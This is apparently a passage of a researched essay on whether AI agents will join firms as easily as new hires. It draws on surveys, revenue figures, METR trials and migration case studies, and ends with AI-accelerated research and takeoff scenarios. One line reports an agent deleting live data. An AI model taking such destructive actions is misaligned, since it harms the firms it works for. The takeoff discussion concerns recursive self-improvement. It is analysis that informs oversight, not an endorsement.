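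The forecast period has a year left. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, judged that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure were on track or correct by May 2026, while most of the political ones were not. Progress has been best on longer work, since within months of the essay OpenAI released a model that reasons at length before answering. Computer use has also improved quickly. Patel and Amodei were still arguing in 2026 about the first requirement, learning how a particular company works.

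Narayanan doubts that drop-in workers will succeed at all. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he compares them to electricity, which disappointed factory owners when they used it only to replace steam. But a more efficient motor saved only on fuel, a tiny part of a factory's costs. Pay is a much larger share of an office's costs, so an agent that did an existing job cheaply could be worth having even if the firm changed nothing else. The larger gains from redesigning the firm could still take decades, as they did in factories.

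Some firms have already done part of the preparation. In a working paper described by UCLA Anderson Review, Gregor Schubert finds that companies that invested heavily in remote work during the pandemic have since adopted generative AI faster than similar firms, and have also cut remote hiring faster. This fits Aschenbrenner's picture, because remote work is already done through messages and shared files, so an agent can take over some of it without anyone having to digitize it first.

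### How agents differ from new employees

Immigrants don't join an economy immediately. Economic Innovation Group's *Exceptional by Design* (2025), a report on skilled immigration to the United States, says that simple paperwork can take years and that the visa system makes it prohibitively difficult to start a company. Someone who could be productive on the first day may have to wait a long time for permission to start. Byrnes's comparison is about ability, and immigrants do often thrive once they have a visa. But agents will need permissions too, and being more capable doesn't necessarily shorten the wait.

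Existing law also covers employees. A contract sets out their duties, a manager supervises them, and those who do serious harm can lose their jobs or professional licences, or go to prison. None of this yet exists for agents. Employers already pay for many of their employees' mistakes, so paying for an agent's would not be entirely new. However, a hospital can't send an agent before a medical board, and it has to agree with its insurer and the AI supplier on who pays when something goes wrong. The AI as Normal Technology keynote mentions that companies that rushed to automate are already discovering legal liabilities, for example after an agent deletes live data.

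An agent's ability to read all of a firm's files in minutes helps only if the firm permits it. Most employees can see their own team's documents but not everyone else's salaries, the company's legal advice or every customer's record. An agent that had read everything would know more than any employee, and an outsider who tricked it or stole its password might get all of that information at once. The firm could give the agent only the access a new employee in the same job would have, but then somebody would have to approve each request for more. Palantir's engineers spent most of their short trials waiting for such approvals, and faster reading would not have shortened the wait.

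Copies of an AI agent that share what they learn also share their errors. Suppose each of 1,000 clerks has a 1% chance of misunderstanding a new tax rule. If they learn it independently, about ten will probably get it wrong, and there is practically no chance that all of them will. If the clerks are copies of one agent that all rely on the same lesson, there is a 99% chance that none of them gets it wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases, but only the firm with the agents risks sending every customer a wrong bill. That firm can correct all the copies at once if somebody notices the error, but a careful firm still has good reason to test an agent much longer than it would test a recruit.

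A firm can hire an AI agent without guesswork only if the agent works as well in the new job as it did in the old one. Narayanan's team at Princeton measures this by checking whether an agent gives consistent results, still works after small changes, detects its own failures and fails in ways that people can repair. An agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case a firm can give it only those tasks. Or it might fail at random on any task, in which case it would complete the same task five days in a row only 17% of the time. The benchmarks the team examined did not distinguish between these two cases. Across models that three leading companies released over roughly two years, accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

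Some practitioners therefore treat agents more like trainees. In *How do you diffuse AI into the real world?* (2026), Varun Shenoy, whose company Long Lake has an interest in selling this approach, recommends that businesses start with an assistant that works alongside a person and give it more independence in steps, rather than start with an unproven AI co-worker. This resembles a probation period, which is compatible with the new-hire argument but makes the first months slower.

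New employees also take months to become useful. Aschenbrenner thought a clever recruit would be quite useful after one month, and Amodei mentioned six months for a programmer to understand a company's code. An agent that learned no faster than a person would therefore settle into a job far sooner than most organisations install an ERP system. But firms usually hire people a few at a time, into jobs that already exist. A firm that handed half its work to agents in one year would also have to decide who supervises them, who answers to customers and what the remaining staff should do. The time a new employee takes to settle in is a poor guide to how long those decisions would take.

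### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that AI may have to learn each firm's unwritten knowledge separately. Learning in one firm would then do little to speed up learning in the next.

Amodei replied to a version of this objection in Patel's interview. He said programmers seldom complain that Claude Code lacks a year's experience at their company, because it reads the company's code and learns much of what a new programmer would need months to learn. At the time, models could take in about a million tokens, or pieces of text, at once, which Amodei compared to days or weeks of human reading. Patel objected that code is a special case, because programmers have already written down most of what matters in it, and few other jobs leave such a complete record.

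Patel's video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. When he asked language models to pick the best clips from a transcript, they did perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, but he had no way to coach them over time as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a sufficiently capable agent could study the earlier interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and ask Patel and the staff questions. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do this within one to three years. Patel had written in December 2025 that AI might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as a human.

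An agent that can ask questions could recover some unwritten knowledge without any new way of learning. In Constantin's example of two identical columns of sensor data, someone who knew the machine could explain them in a minute. The agent would ask about them, and could do so at any hour, but it would still have to wait for a busy engineer who might not want to help. The amount of unwritten knowledge can also shrink. Pike (2026), in *The Brains of the Operation*, observes that most company information goes unrecorded, but that recent AI tools make more of it worth recording. Once a firm transcribes its meetings and logs its decisions for its current agents, later agents will have more written information to use.

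Even in programming, reading the code solves only part of the problem. The AI as Normal Technology keynote divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging it, and delivering it, which includes testing it, connecting it to customers' systems and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging made up only about a third of the work before coding agents arrived. If so, an agent that did that part instantly would let the same people produce 50% more. The other stages could get faster too, but mainly if firms trusted agents to decide what customers need and to take responsibility for the result.

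### Amodei's "fast, but not instant"

Amodei expects AI to spread faster than any previous technology, but not instantly. A developer can simply install Claude Code, whereas a large company has to put it through legal, security and compliance reviews and then set it up for everybody. Its leaders have to be convinced that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, explain the decision to managers two levels below, and plan the rollout to 3,000 developers. Some customers shorten their usual purchasing process because they find the product so useful.

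A firm reviews each job applicant separately, but it has to review an AI product only once before it can start thousands of copies. Suppose a company wants the equivalent of 3,000 more workers. If it can recruit 20 people a week, it will need almost three years. If it spends nine months reviewing an agent and three months rolling it out, it will have all of that capacity after one year, but none for most of that year. Adoption that looks stalled from outside could therefore be about to rise sharply. Later versions may need another review, but probably a shorter one.

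Amodei has a commercial interest in this account, since it implies that customers want the agent and that slow sales reflect their procedures rather than its weaknesses. But Anthropic's spending suggests that he takes the delays seriously. He said in the same interview that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be one or two years away, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another year or two to follow, and at most five. Anthropic must order computing power a year or two ahead, and he said that buying enough for the fastest scenario would bankrupt the company if the revenue came even one year late.

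Narayanan and Kapoor expect much longer delays. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that even AI that met some agreed definition of AGI would need many complementary innovations before it raised productivity across industries, and that these would come only as fast as people and societies can change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their original essay, attributes slow adoption to institutions, not the technology. It proposes search engines, social media and smartphones as better comparisons than the personal computer because they spread in years rather than decades. But it accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about diffusion, and objects mainly to calling AI "normal". Forecasts of economic takeoff still have to account for slow institutions, even if their slowness reveals little about AI itself.

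### Agents that use the same screens as people

An agent that can operate ordinary programs through the screen doesn't need engineers to build a connection to each one, which would remove one of the most common technical delays. Some doctors copy AI-drafted notes into their hospital's EHR by hand because the two programs don't work together, and an agent could do the copying. It could also read documents such as the scanned, handwritten quality tests that Constantin heard about at an aerospace manufacturer.

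By early 2026, AI models could use computers fairly well but not reliably. Amodei recalled in the interview that Anthropic's first model with this ability scored about 15% on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday computer programs, and that its models had reached 65% to 70% around fifteen months later. He still named unreliable computer use as one of the things holding back deployment. Given such fast progress, unreliability seems unlikely to remain the main obstacle for long.

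Operating software through the screen works best when an agent takes over office tasks that a person already does by moving information between programs. It doesn't help with a factory machine that can't send out its data. The agent also still needs a login, and somebody has to decide what that login can open. Many firms require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it, so that a single person's error or fraud doesn't go through. If copies of the same agent do both, they may both make the same mistake. The firm would have to keep a person in one of the roles or use two quite different models.

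### Agents that do the migration

Agents might also carry out the integration themselves. Amodei gives the example of a company with an old program that checks software before its release. A model can rewrite the program, but someone has to ask it to, and even that takes time. In the hypothetical 36-month rollout, making the building, data and testing work ten times faster saved 18 months but did not shorten procurement, training or reorganisation.

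Agents could also shorten the reorganisation if they made custom software cheap. Consultants tell organisations to change their procedures to fit a standard package, because custom code is expensive to write and maintain. Birmingham planned to do this but didn't, which proved very expensive. The AI as Normal Technology keynote speculates that coding agents may eventually make it sensible to tailor software to each team. Staff could then keep working as they do now, with much less retraining. But differences between an organisation's sites would also remain. VA sped up its rollout by making hospitals' workflows more alike, and a health system with 170 tailored versions might find it harder to exchange records or move staff between sites.

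Migration by agents should work best where a firm owns its data and software, can check the result automatically and has already decided what it wants. It works less well where the hard part is deciding. An agent could draft three ways to merge two departments' purchasing rules in an afternoon, but it can't make the department heads agree on one. An agent could also have run the tests that Birmingham's council skipped for its general ledger. It is less certain that the council would have postponed the launch after seeing the results, since it went ahead despite several other warnings.

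Cheaper migration could have its largest effect on organisations that haven't started, such as the SAP customers that put off replacing a system that still worked. But the benefit of switching also has to be large enough to get managers' attention, and replacing a working payroll system is seldom their most urgent problem.

### New firms run by AI

A third way around the delays is for new firms to take customers from old ones. A firm that starts with agents has no legacy system to replace and no staff whose jobs depend on the old procedures. Will Larson, writing about AI adoption at the company Imprint, says that real adoption takes knowledge of the problem, experience with AI tools and ordinary IT work (quoted in Willison 2026). In a young company one or two people may cover all three, but in a large one three separate departments have to cooperate.

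Even a company that grows very fast takes time to displace established firms. A newcomer with 0.1% of a market would need about nine years to reach half of it if its share doubled every year, nearly six if it tripled, and just under three if it grew tenfold. Many newcomers starting together would reach half the market between them sooner. Competition could also speed up change at established firms before newcomers displace them, because the threat of losing customers gives managers a reason to push changes through.

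This should happen fastest in services that customers buy online and can leave easily, such as software, translation or routine accounting. It should be slower where a newcomer has to build factories, or where customers face their own migration costs, as with ERP systems. Banks, airlines and drug makers need a licence or official approval. An AI-run newcomer would have to satisfy the same regulators as its rivals, and would probably face more questions about who is responsible.

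Public bodies and licensed monopolies don't face new competitors. Birmingham's residents can't pay their council tax to a better-run council instead, and most households can't switch water companies. These organisations can hire an AI-run contractor, but only through procurement, which caused most of the delay in the NHS chest-scan programme. Customers and voters can complain, and a government can impose a deadline, but Britain's telephone service, which had no competitors, wasn't fully automated until 1976.

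### How far premise 3 holds

Premise 3 is therefore too broad. It holds for agents that still need people to set them up for each job, which on Patel's account included the leading models of late 2025. It would fail in much of the private economy for agents that could learn a job as a person does. Such agents would use existing software through its normal interface, do most of the technical migration, and ask employees about anything they couldn't find in the files. A private firm that wanted them might spend months on review and supervised trials, or perhaps a year or two if it is large, instead of the several years that big systems have usually taken.

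Even very capable agents would face most of these delays in hospitals, councils, utilities and other organisations where the law or public accountability determines how quickly things change. Such agents would shorten the technical work, but somebody would still have to authorise them and answer for what they do, and these organisations can take years over that without losing customers to faster competitors. The past record of slow integration is a reasonable guide for these organisations, but a poor one for a software start-up.

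## What company use of AI agents in 2025 and 2026 shows

Since about early 2025, firms have been able to buy AI agents that do useful office work, which provides some direct evidence on premise 3. Two views of what limits firms' use of agents make different predictions. On the friction view, organisations are the main obstacle, so even capable agents will go unused while firms negotiate contracts, arrange access to data and decide who is responsible for mistakes. On the ability view, which Patel holds, firms use agents little because the agents can't yet do most jobs, and use will jump in each kind of work once agents can do it.

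### Why the older record barely separates the two views

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone between two explanations. If *F* is the friction view, *A* the ability view and *E* the slow record of ERP and EHR projects, then:

P(*F* given *E*) = P(*E* given *F*) × P(*F*) / [P(*E* given *F*) × P(*F*) + P(*E* given *A*) × P(*A*)]

Suppose someone starts with 50% on each view. They think a record this slow had a 90% chance of occurring if the friction view is right and a 70% chance if the ability view is right. The second figure is high because people who hold the ability view also expect old software to take years to install, since it couldn't learn a job or connect itself to anything. The probability of the friction view then rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35), or about 56%. The numbers are illustrative, but any pair of similar likelihoods gives a small shift.

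More cases of slow IT projects add little evidence, because anyone who already knows that ERP projects take years will expect the next one to take years too, whichever view they hold. Counting ten slow projects as separate evidence with the same likelihoods would wrongly raise the probability to 92%. A single observation with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 would move an undecided person to 80%, much further than more reports on failed IT projects should, but it would have to involve AI that is good at the work in question.

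| What to observe | If friction dominates | If ability dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Different firms with the same agent and similar tasks | Use differs widely | Use is similar |
| The months after a much better model comes out | Use rises slowly | Use jumps in the tasks it has newly mastered |
| Different tasks within one firm | Use depends on who controls the data and approvals | Use depends on how well the agent does each task |
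| Human help with installation | Firms keep needing it | The need shrinks as agents improve |

### How many firms and workers use AI

In the latest US Census Bureau figures, 25.0% of business establishments use AI and another 28.2% expect to start within six months (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). In computing and publishing, more than 60% use it. The current overall share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier. The Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover AI in any business function, so earlier figures aren't comparable.

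The Census figure counts a corner shop and a bank branch equally and includes any use of AI at all. Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their own jobs. The figures below come from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* and *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, and from Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Share of US employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
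|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 28% | 32% |
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 50% | 53% |

Daily use rose by three points in each half-year, although models improved a great deal. The friction view predicts this steady rise. The ability view can also explain it, because AI may become good enough for different jobs at different times, and many small jumps add up to a steady rise.

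Most of this use is shallow. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of 38,375 American adults and finds that 55% of workers don't use AI even monthly. Only 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. In organisations that have introduced AI, 65% of employees told Gallup that it had helped their productivity, while 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) adds that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but that most see no change in how much they collaborate. These users have mostly fitted AI into their existing jobs, as factory owners first fitted electric motors into existing factories.

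### Why profits have not followed

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. That is far above the Census figure, partly because over a third of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

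Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Over that year, the share who said their organisation had moved beyond experiments and pilots to scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%. Eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive. In 2025, 32% had expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year, but only 14% reported in 2026 that it had.

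Tara Balakrishnan of McKinsey concludes that the limit is increasingly "the organization's ability to absorb change". The survey gives this some support. About 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of this group said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. But the group had only 92 people, and a firm may redesign its work because AI already does it well. McKinsey also earns money by advising firms on reorganisation.

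A flat profit figure is weaker evidence against AI's usefulness than it looks. Firms that are still reorganising should show costs before gains, as in the productivity J-curve. Competition can also force firms to pass savings on to customers, so an industry can become more productive without becoming more profitable. The question was only whether AI contributed to profit at all, so a firm whose gain tripled during the year would not change the result.

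Use of agents has grown mainly at large firms. The share of organisations scaling agents in at least one function rose from 27% to 40% among those with over $1 billion in revenue, and stayed at 22% among smaller ones. If complexity were the main obstacle, as it was when firms left their mainframes, large firms should have lagged. They may be ahead because they can afford the engineers and lawyers that integration requires, though needing those specialists would still be a kind of friction.

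The price of AI is a separate obstacle that neither view emphasises. A fifth of respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Even when an agent can do a task and the firm is ready to let it, running the agent may cost more than the task is worth.

### What the AI laboratories earn

AI laboratories' revenue has grown much faster than the surveys of use would suggest. Laboratories usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, and that the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. By the end of October, Anthropic's run rate alone had reached about $81 billion, according to a securities filing cited in *Anthropic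 Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

OpenAI's annualized revenue is less certain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion in October, but Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, still used about $70 billion in late November. The two companies' combined run rate was therefore between $131 billion and $151 billion, at least four times its level at the start of the year.

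This revenue is still small by Patel's comparison with knowledge workers' pay, since $131 billion is about 1.3% of $10 trillion, the low end of his figure. But its growth is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the friction view, because customers that needed three years to approve a purchase could not have quadrupled their spending in ten months.

AI revenue can still come from a narrow group of customers. Some of it comes from consumers, and much business spending may come from programmers and start-ups, which Amodei says adopt AI early. Revenue also rises when each task uses more computation. Michael Chui of McKinsey notes that the price per token has fallen, but firms' token use has risen even faster. Anthropic warned that its growth may slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

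### The claim that 95% of pilots returned nothing

The most quoted evidence that firms can't make AI work is *The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's NANDA project published in mid-2025. It said 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, despite $30–40 billion of investment. Aditya Challapally and colleagues based it on interviews with people at 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders they met at conferences, and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

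The 95% figure refers to task-specific tools, which firms build or buy for a particular process. About 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into use successfully. The other 95% include the 80% that had not run a pilot. Of the organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded. Many more organisations, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots.

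"Success" meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. The researchers looked for returns about six months after a pilot, which is early for a change that requires reorganisation. A tool that saved each employee an hour a week might not show up in the accounts. The researchers called their numbers only "directionally accurate" because the figures came from interviews, not company records.

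The sample is also very small. If the 5% came from the interviews, it represents two or three of 52 organisations. Three successes in a random sample of 52 would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%, and this sample was not random. The NANDA project also develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had some incentive to conclude that existing tools were inadequate.

The report's own explanation is closer to the ability view, although journalists often cited the report as proof of organisational failure. Challapally and colleagues blamed tools that did not remember feedback or adapt to a firm's way of working, which is the weakness Patel complained about. They also found that the most successful mid-sized firms went from pilot to full use in about 90 days, while large enterprises took nine months or more, which supports the friction view. Both periods are far shorter than a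 typical ERP project.

### METR's trials of programmers

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran the best-known experiment on whether AI speeds up skilled work. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

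That result comes from tests of models that are now nearly two years old. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time needed by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had also been in the first trial, and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new recruits. Both estimates are consistent with no effect, as the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

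Becker and colleagues don't trust these estimates, because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI probably helped most. These programmers worked on their own projects and needed nobody's permission to use AI. Within about a year, a good share of them had gone from trying AI tools to turning down paid work that required them to work without them.

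*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the same data, found a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So programmers seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much.

In the spring of 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as making an interactive chart of their data. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, reported the smallest gains. The true effects are probably smaller than respondents reported.

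METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave AI to every participant, which avoids the problem of programmers who refuse to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were roughly 1.8 times as fast. This pilot covers one task and doesn't measure the gain over working without AI. But it suggests that a firm with an agent already in place can get a large improvement by switching models, without a new integration project.

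### How much time AI saves in migration

An agent that shortens integration would be more direct evidence against the friction view than one that writes new programs. The clearest results come from technology companies changing their own code.

- Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in August 2024 that the company's AI tool had cut the time to upgrade a typical program to a newer version of the Java language from 50 developer-days to a few hours. He put the total saving at 4,500 developer-years.
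- Airbnb's engineers reported in March 2025 that they had converted nearly 3,500 test files to a new framework in six weeks, after estimating that it would take a year and a half of engineering time by hand.
- Stoyan Nikolov and colleagues at Google described in 2025 how AI wrote 80% of the code changes in a project to replace one kind of identification number throughout a very large system. The engineers estimated that it halved the total time.

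All three savings rest on estimates of how long the work would otherwise have taken, and Amazon sells its tool. Airbnb also compares calendar time with engineering time. Google's smaller figure is probably the better guide to a complicated system because it covers the whole job, including the work people did. In the hypothetical 36-month rollout, halving the time for building, data and testing would cut the total to 26 months, while making those stages ten times faster would cut it to 18.

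Older code is a different problem because often nobody remembers what it does. Morgan Stanley told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that its AI tool had translated nine million lines of old code into plain-English descriptions, which programmers could then use to write modern versions. The bank estimated that this had saved 280,000 hours. Migrations are slowed by knowledge that was never written down, and such a tool recovers some of it, but it can't determine which of the old rules the bank still needs.

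Hobbyists have gone further with video games. 404 Media reported in October 2026 that they were using AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial games from the finished programs, which used to take teams of volunteers years. The hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing and said that AI had broken the community side of the work. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the task suits agents well because they can automatically check each attempt against the original game and keep trying until it matches.

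A firm that has lost the source code of a legacy system could use the same method. Most ERP migrations lack such a clear target, because the new system is meant to work differently from the old one. There are also few good measurements of AI's effect on complete ERP projects, so the argument that agents will shorten them relies mainly on results from coding.

Cheap code may let some firms avoid buying software packages. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent with coding agents. But a firm still has to connect what it builds to its other systems and maintain it, and forgoing one product or feature is a much smaller change than replacing a payroll system.

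### Engineers inside customers' firms

AI laboratories are also paying people to do integration. These forward-deployed engineers set up the AI at a customer's offices, much as Palantir's staff did with its software. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that monthly job listings for the role had risen more than 800% between January and September, though from a low base. OpenAI expected its new team to reach about 50 engineers that year, and Anthropic planned to expand its own fivefold.

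If the new-hire argument held for today's agents, customers would not need these engineers, so their growing numbers are good evidence that integration friction persists with current AI. But the hiring also shows that spending money can reduce the friction. A laboratory that expects to earn millions from a customer can afford to send several engineers for months, and what they learn at one bank may save time at the next.

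The hours of engineering per deployment would be better evidence in this dispute than the number of engineers, because demand for engineers rises with the number of customers even if each one needs less help. If the hours fall quickly with each new model, the engineers have been making up for something the agents couldn't do. If the hours stay level while the agents improve, most of the work is probably getting permission and agreement, as Constantin found at Palantir.

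### Software development against other office work

Agents have advanced furthest in software. According to Gallup, 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries it tracks. In McKinsey's survey, 31% of large organisations were scaling coding agents in mid-2026, little more than a year after the first widely used ones came out. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few AI-heavy industries, but not more broadly.

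The ability view explains this easily. Developers can train a model on tasks whose results a computer can check, and code is one of the best examples. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's evaluations from November 2026, models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, and its staff found none of the results useful. Much office work requires that kind of judgement, which may be why companies use agents less for it.

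Software also has unusually little friction, which weakens the comparison. Programmers keep their work as text in shared, well-organised repositories, they can undo a bad change, and many can install a new tool themselves. The friction view therefore also predicts that software comes first. If someone gave the two views even odds, and thought the contrast had a 90% chance of appearing under the ability view and a 60% chance under the friction view, they would move to 60% in favour of ability. That shift is not much larger than the one the ERP record produced in the other direction.

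Comparisons within software development, where the kind of work is roughly constant, show more friction. Tinkoff and colleagues found that technology companies use agents for software engineering much more often than companies in other industries do. Any firm can buy the same agents, so much of this difference must come from the firms themselves, including the age and condition of their code.

AI tools also increase coding activity much more than they increase finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, which found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%. The programmers started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. App stores received more new software, but people did not download more of it.

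Amdahl's law gives about the right answer here. If writing code is a third of the work, as Narayanan estimates, and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes 79% as long as before and output rises by 27%. This is close to 30% partly by luck, since more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. Still, the calculation shows that a large gain in one stage can produce a small gain overall even if nobody resists the technology. Demirer and colleagues expect AI to take over some of the later stages as it improves. If they are right, some of what now looks like friction is also due to what AI cannot yet do.

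On balance, the contrast favours the ability view about when people start using agents, since programmers took them up within months of their becoming useful, often inside the same large firms that spend years on an ERP system. The friction view better explains how much a firm then gains, because people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. Routine accounting would be a better test than software. Agents should become good at bank reconciliation because a computer can check whether the accounts balance, but a firm also needs its managers and auditors to accept the result. If agents master that work and most firms still do it by hand two years later, friction will be the more likely reason.

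## What slow integration implies for takeoff speed

An AI laboratory can use a new model in its own research long before an accounting firm approves the same model for reconciling bank statements. If laboratory research is enough to produce far superhuman AI, premise 4 (that takeoff has to pass through ordinary organisations) is false for capability takeoff, though it could still be true of economic takeoff.

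### Development or deployment

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the speed of AI research matters little to society, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they doubt that research can speed up as much as some people expect, because AI researchers cluster around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the last decade despite well-known limitations. A study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. If AI research works the same way, a laboratory that used AI to run ten times as many experiments might make much less than ten times the progress.

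The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, expects automated AI research to lead rapidly to superhuman systems. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals and courts, but the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. AI laboratories are lightly regulated and extremely good at using AI, so the usual limits on diffusion are much weaker there. They also have fewer of the problems that delay enterprise projects, because most of their software is recent, the same company controls the model and the data, and a failed experiment doesn't stop anyone from being paid, as a failed payroll system can.

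The two sides also disagree about how much AI must learn from the outside world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took two decades. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so those decades show how inefficiently past AI learned from data. This reply is good for skills but weaker for facts that take time to appear, since even a perfect learner would need at least five years to find out how many patients survive five years on a new drug. Much AI research doesn't involve this kind of wait, because a laboratory can test an idea on its own computers.

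Narayanan and Kapoor's point about deployment also applies inside AI laboratories. A laboratory that lets thousands of agents write its code and run its experiments has deployed them, and mistakes there could affect the next generation of AI. Some risks can therefore arise while hospitals and councils are still negotiating contracts to use AI.

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, sets out what the two groups agree on. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, while being faster and cheaper. They expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They think automating part of AI research will move the bottleneck to another part, so progress will accelerate, but not dramatically. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology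 if it were developed and deployed within the next decade.

Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about whether a laboratory can build strong AGI alone. They think it requires a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it helps to build better successors.

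### How much AI speeds up AI research

Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated who led the work, and people still supervised it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such figures as a way for the public to follow progress.

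Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the speedup. If Claude did 26% of the old workload instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go about 35% faster. To make research ten times as fast, Claude would have to do 90% of that workload instantly. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because some of the work Claude leads would not otherwise have been done.

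METR has made the most thorough outside estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

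METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI's help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

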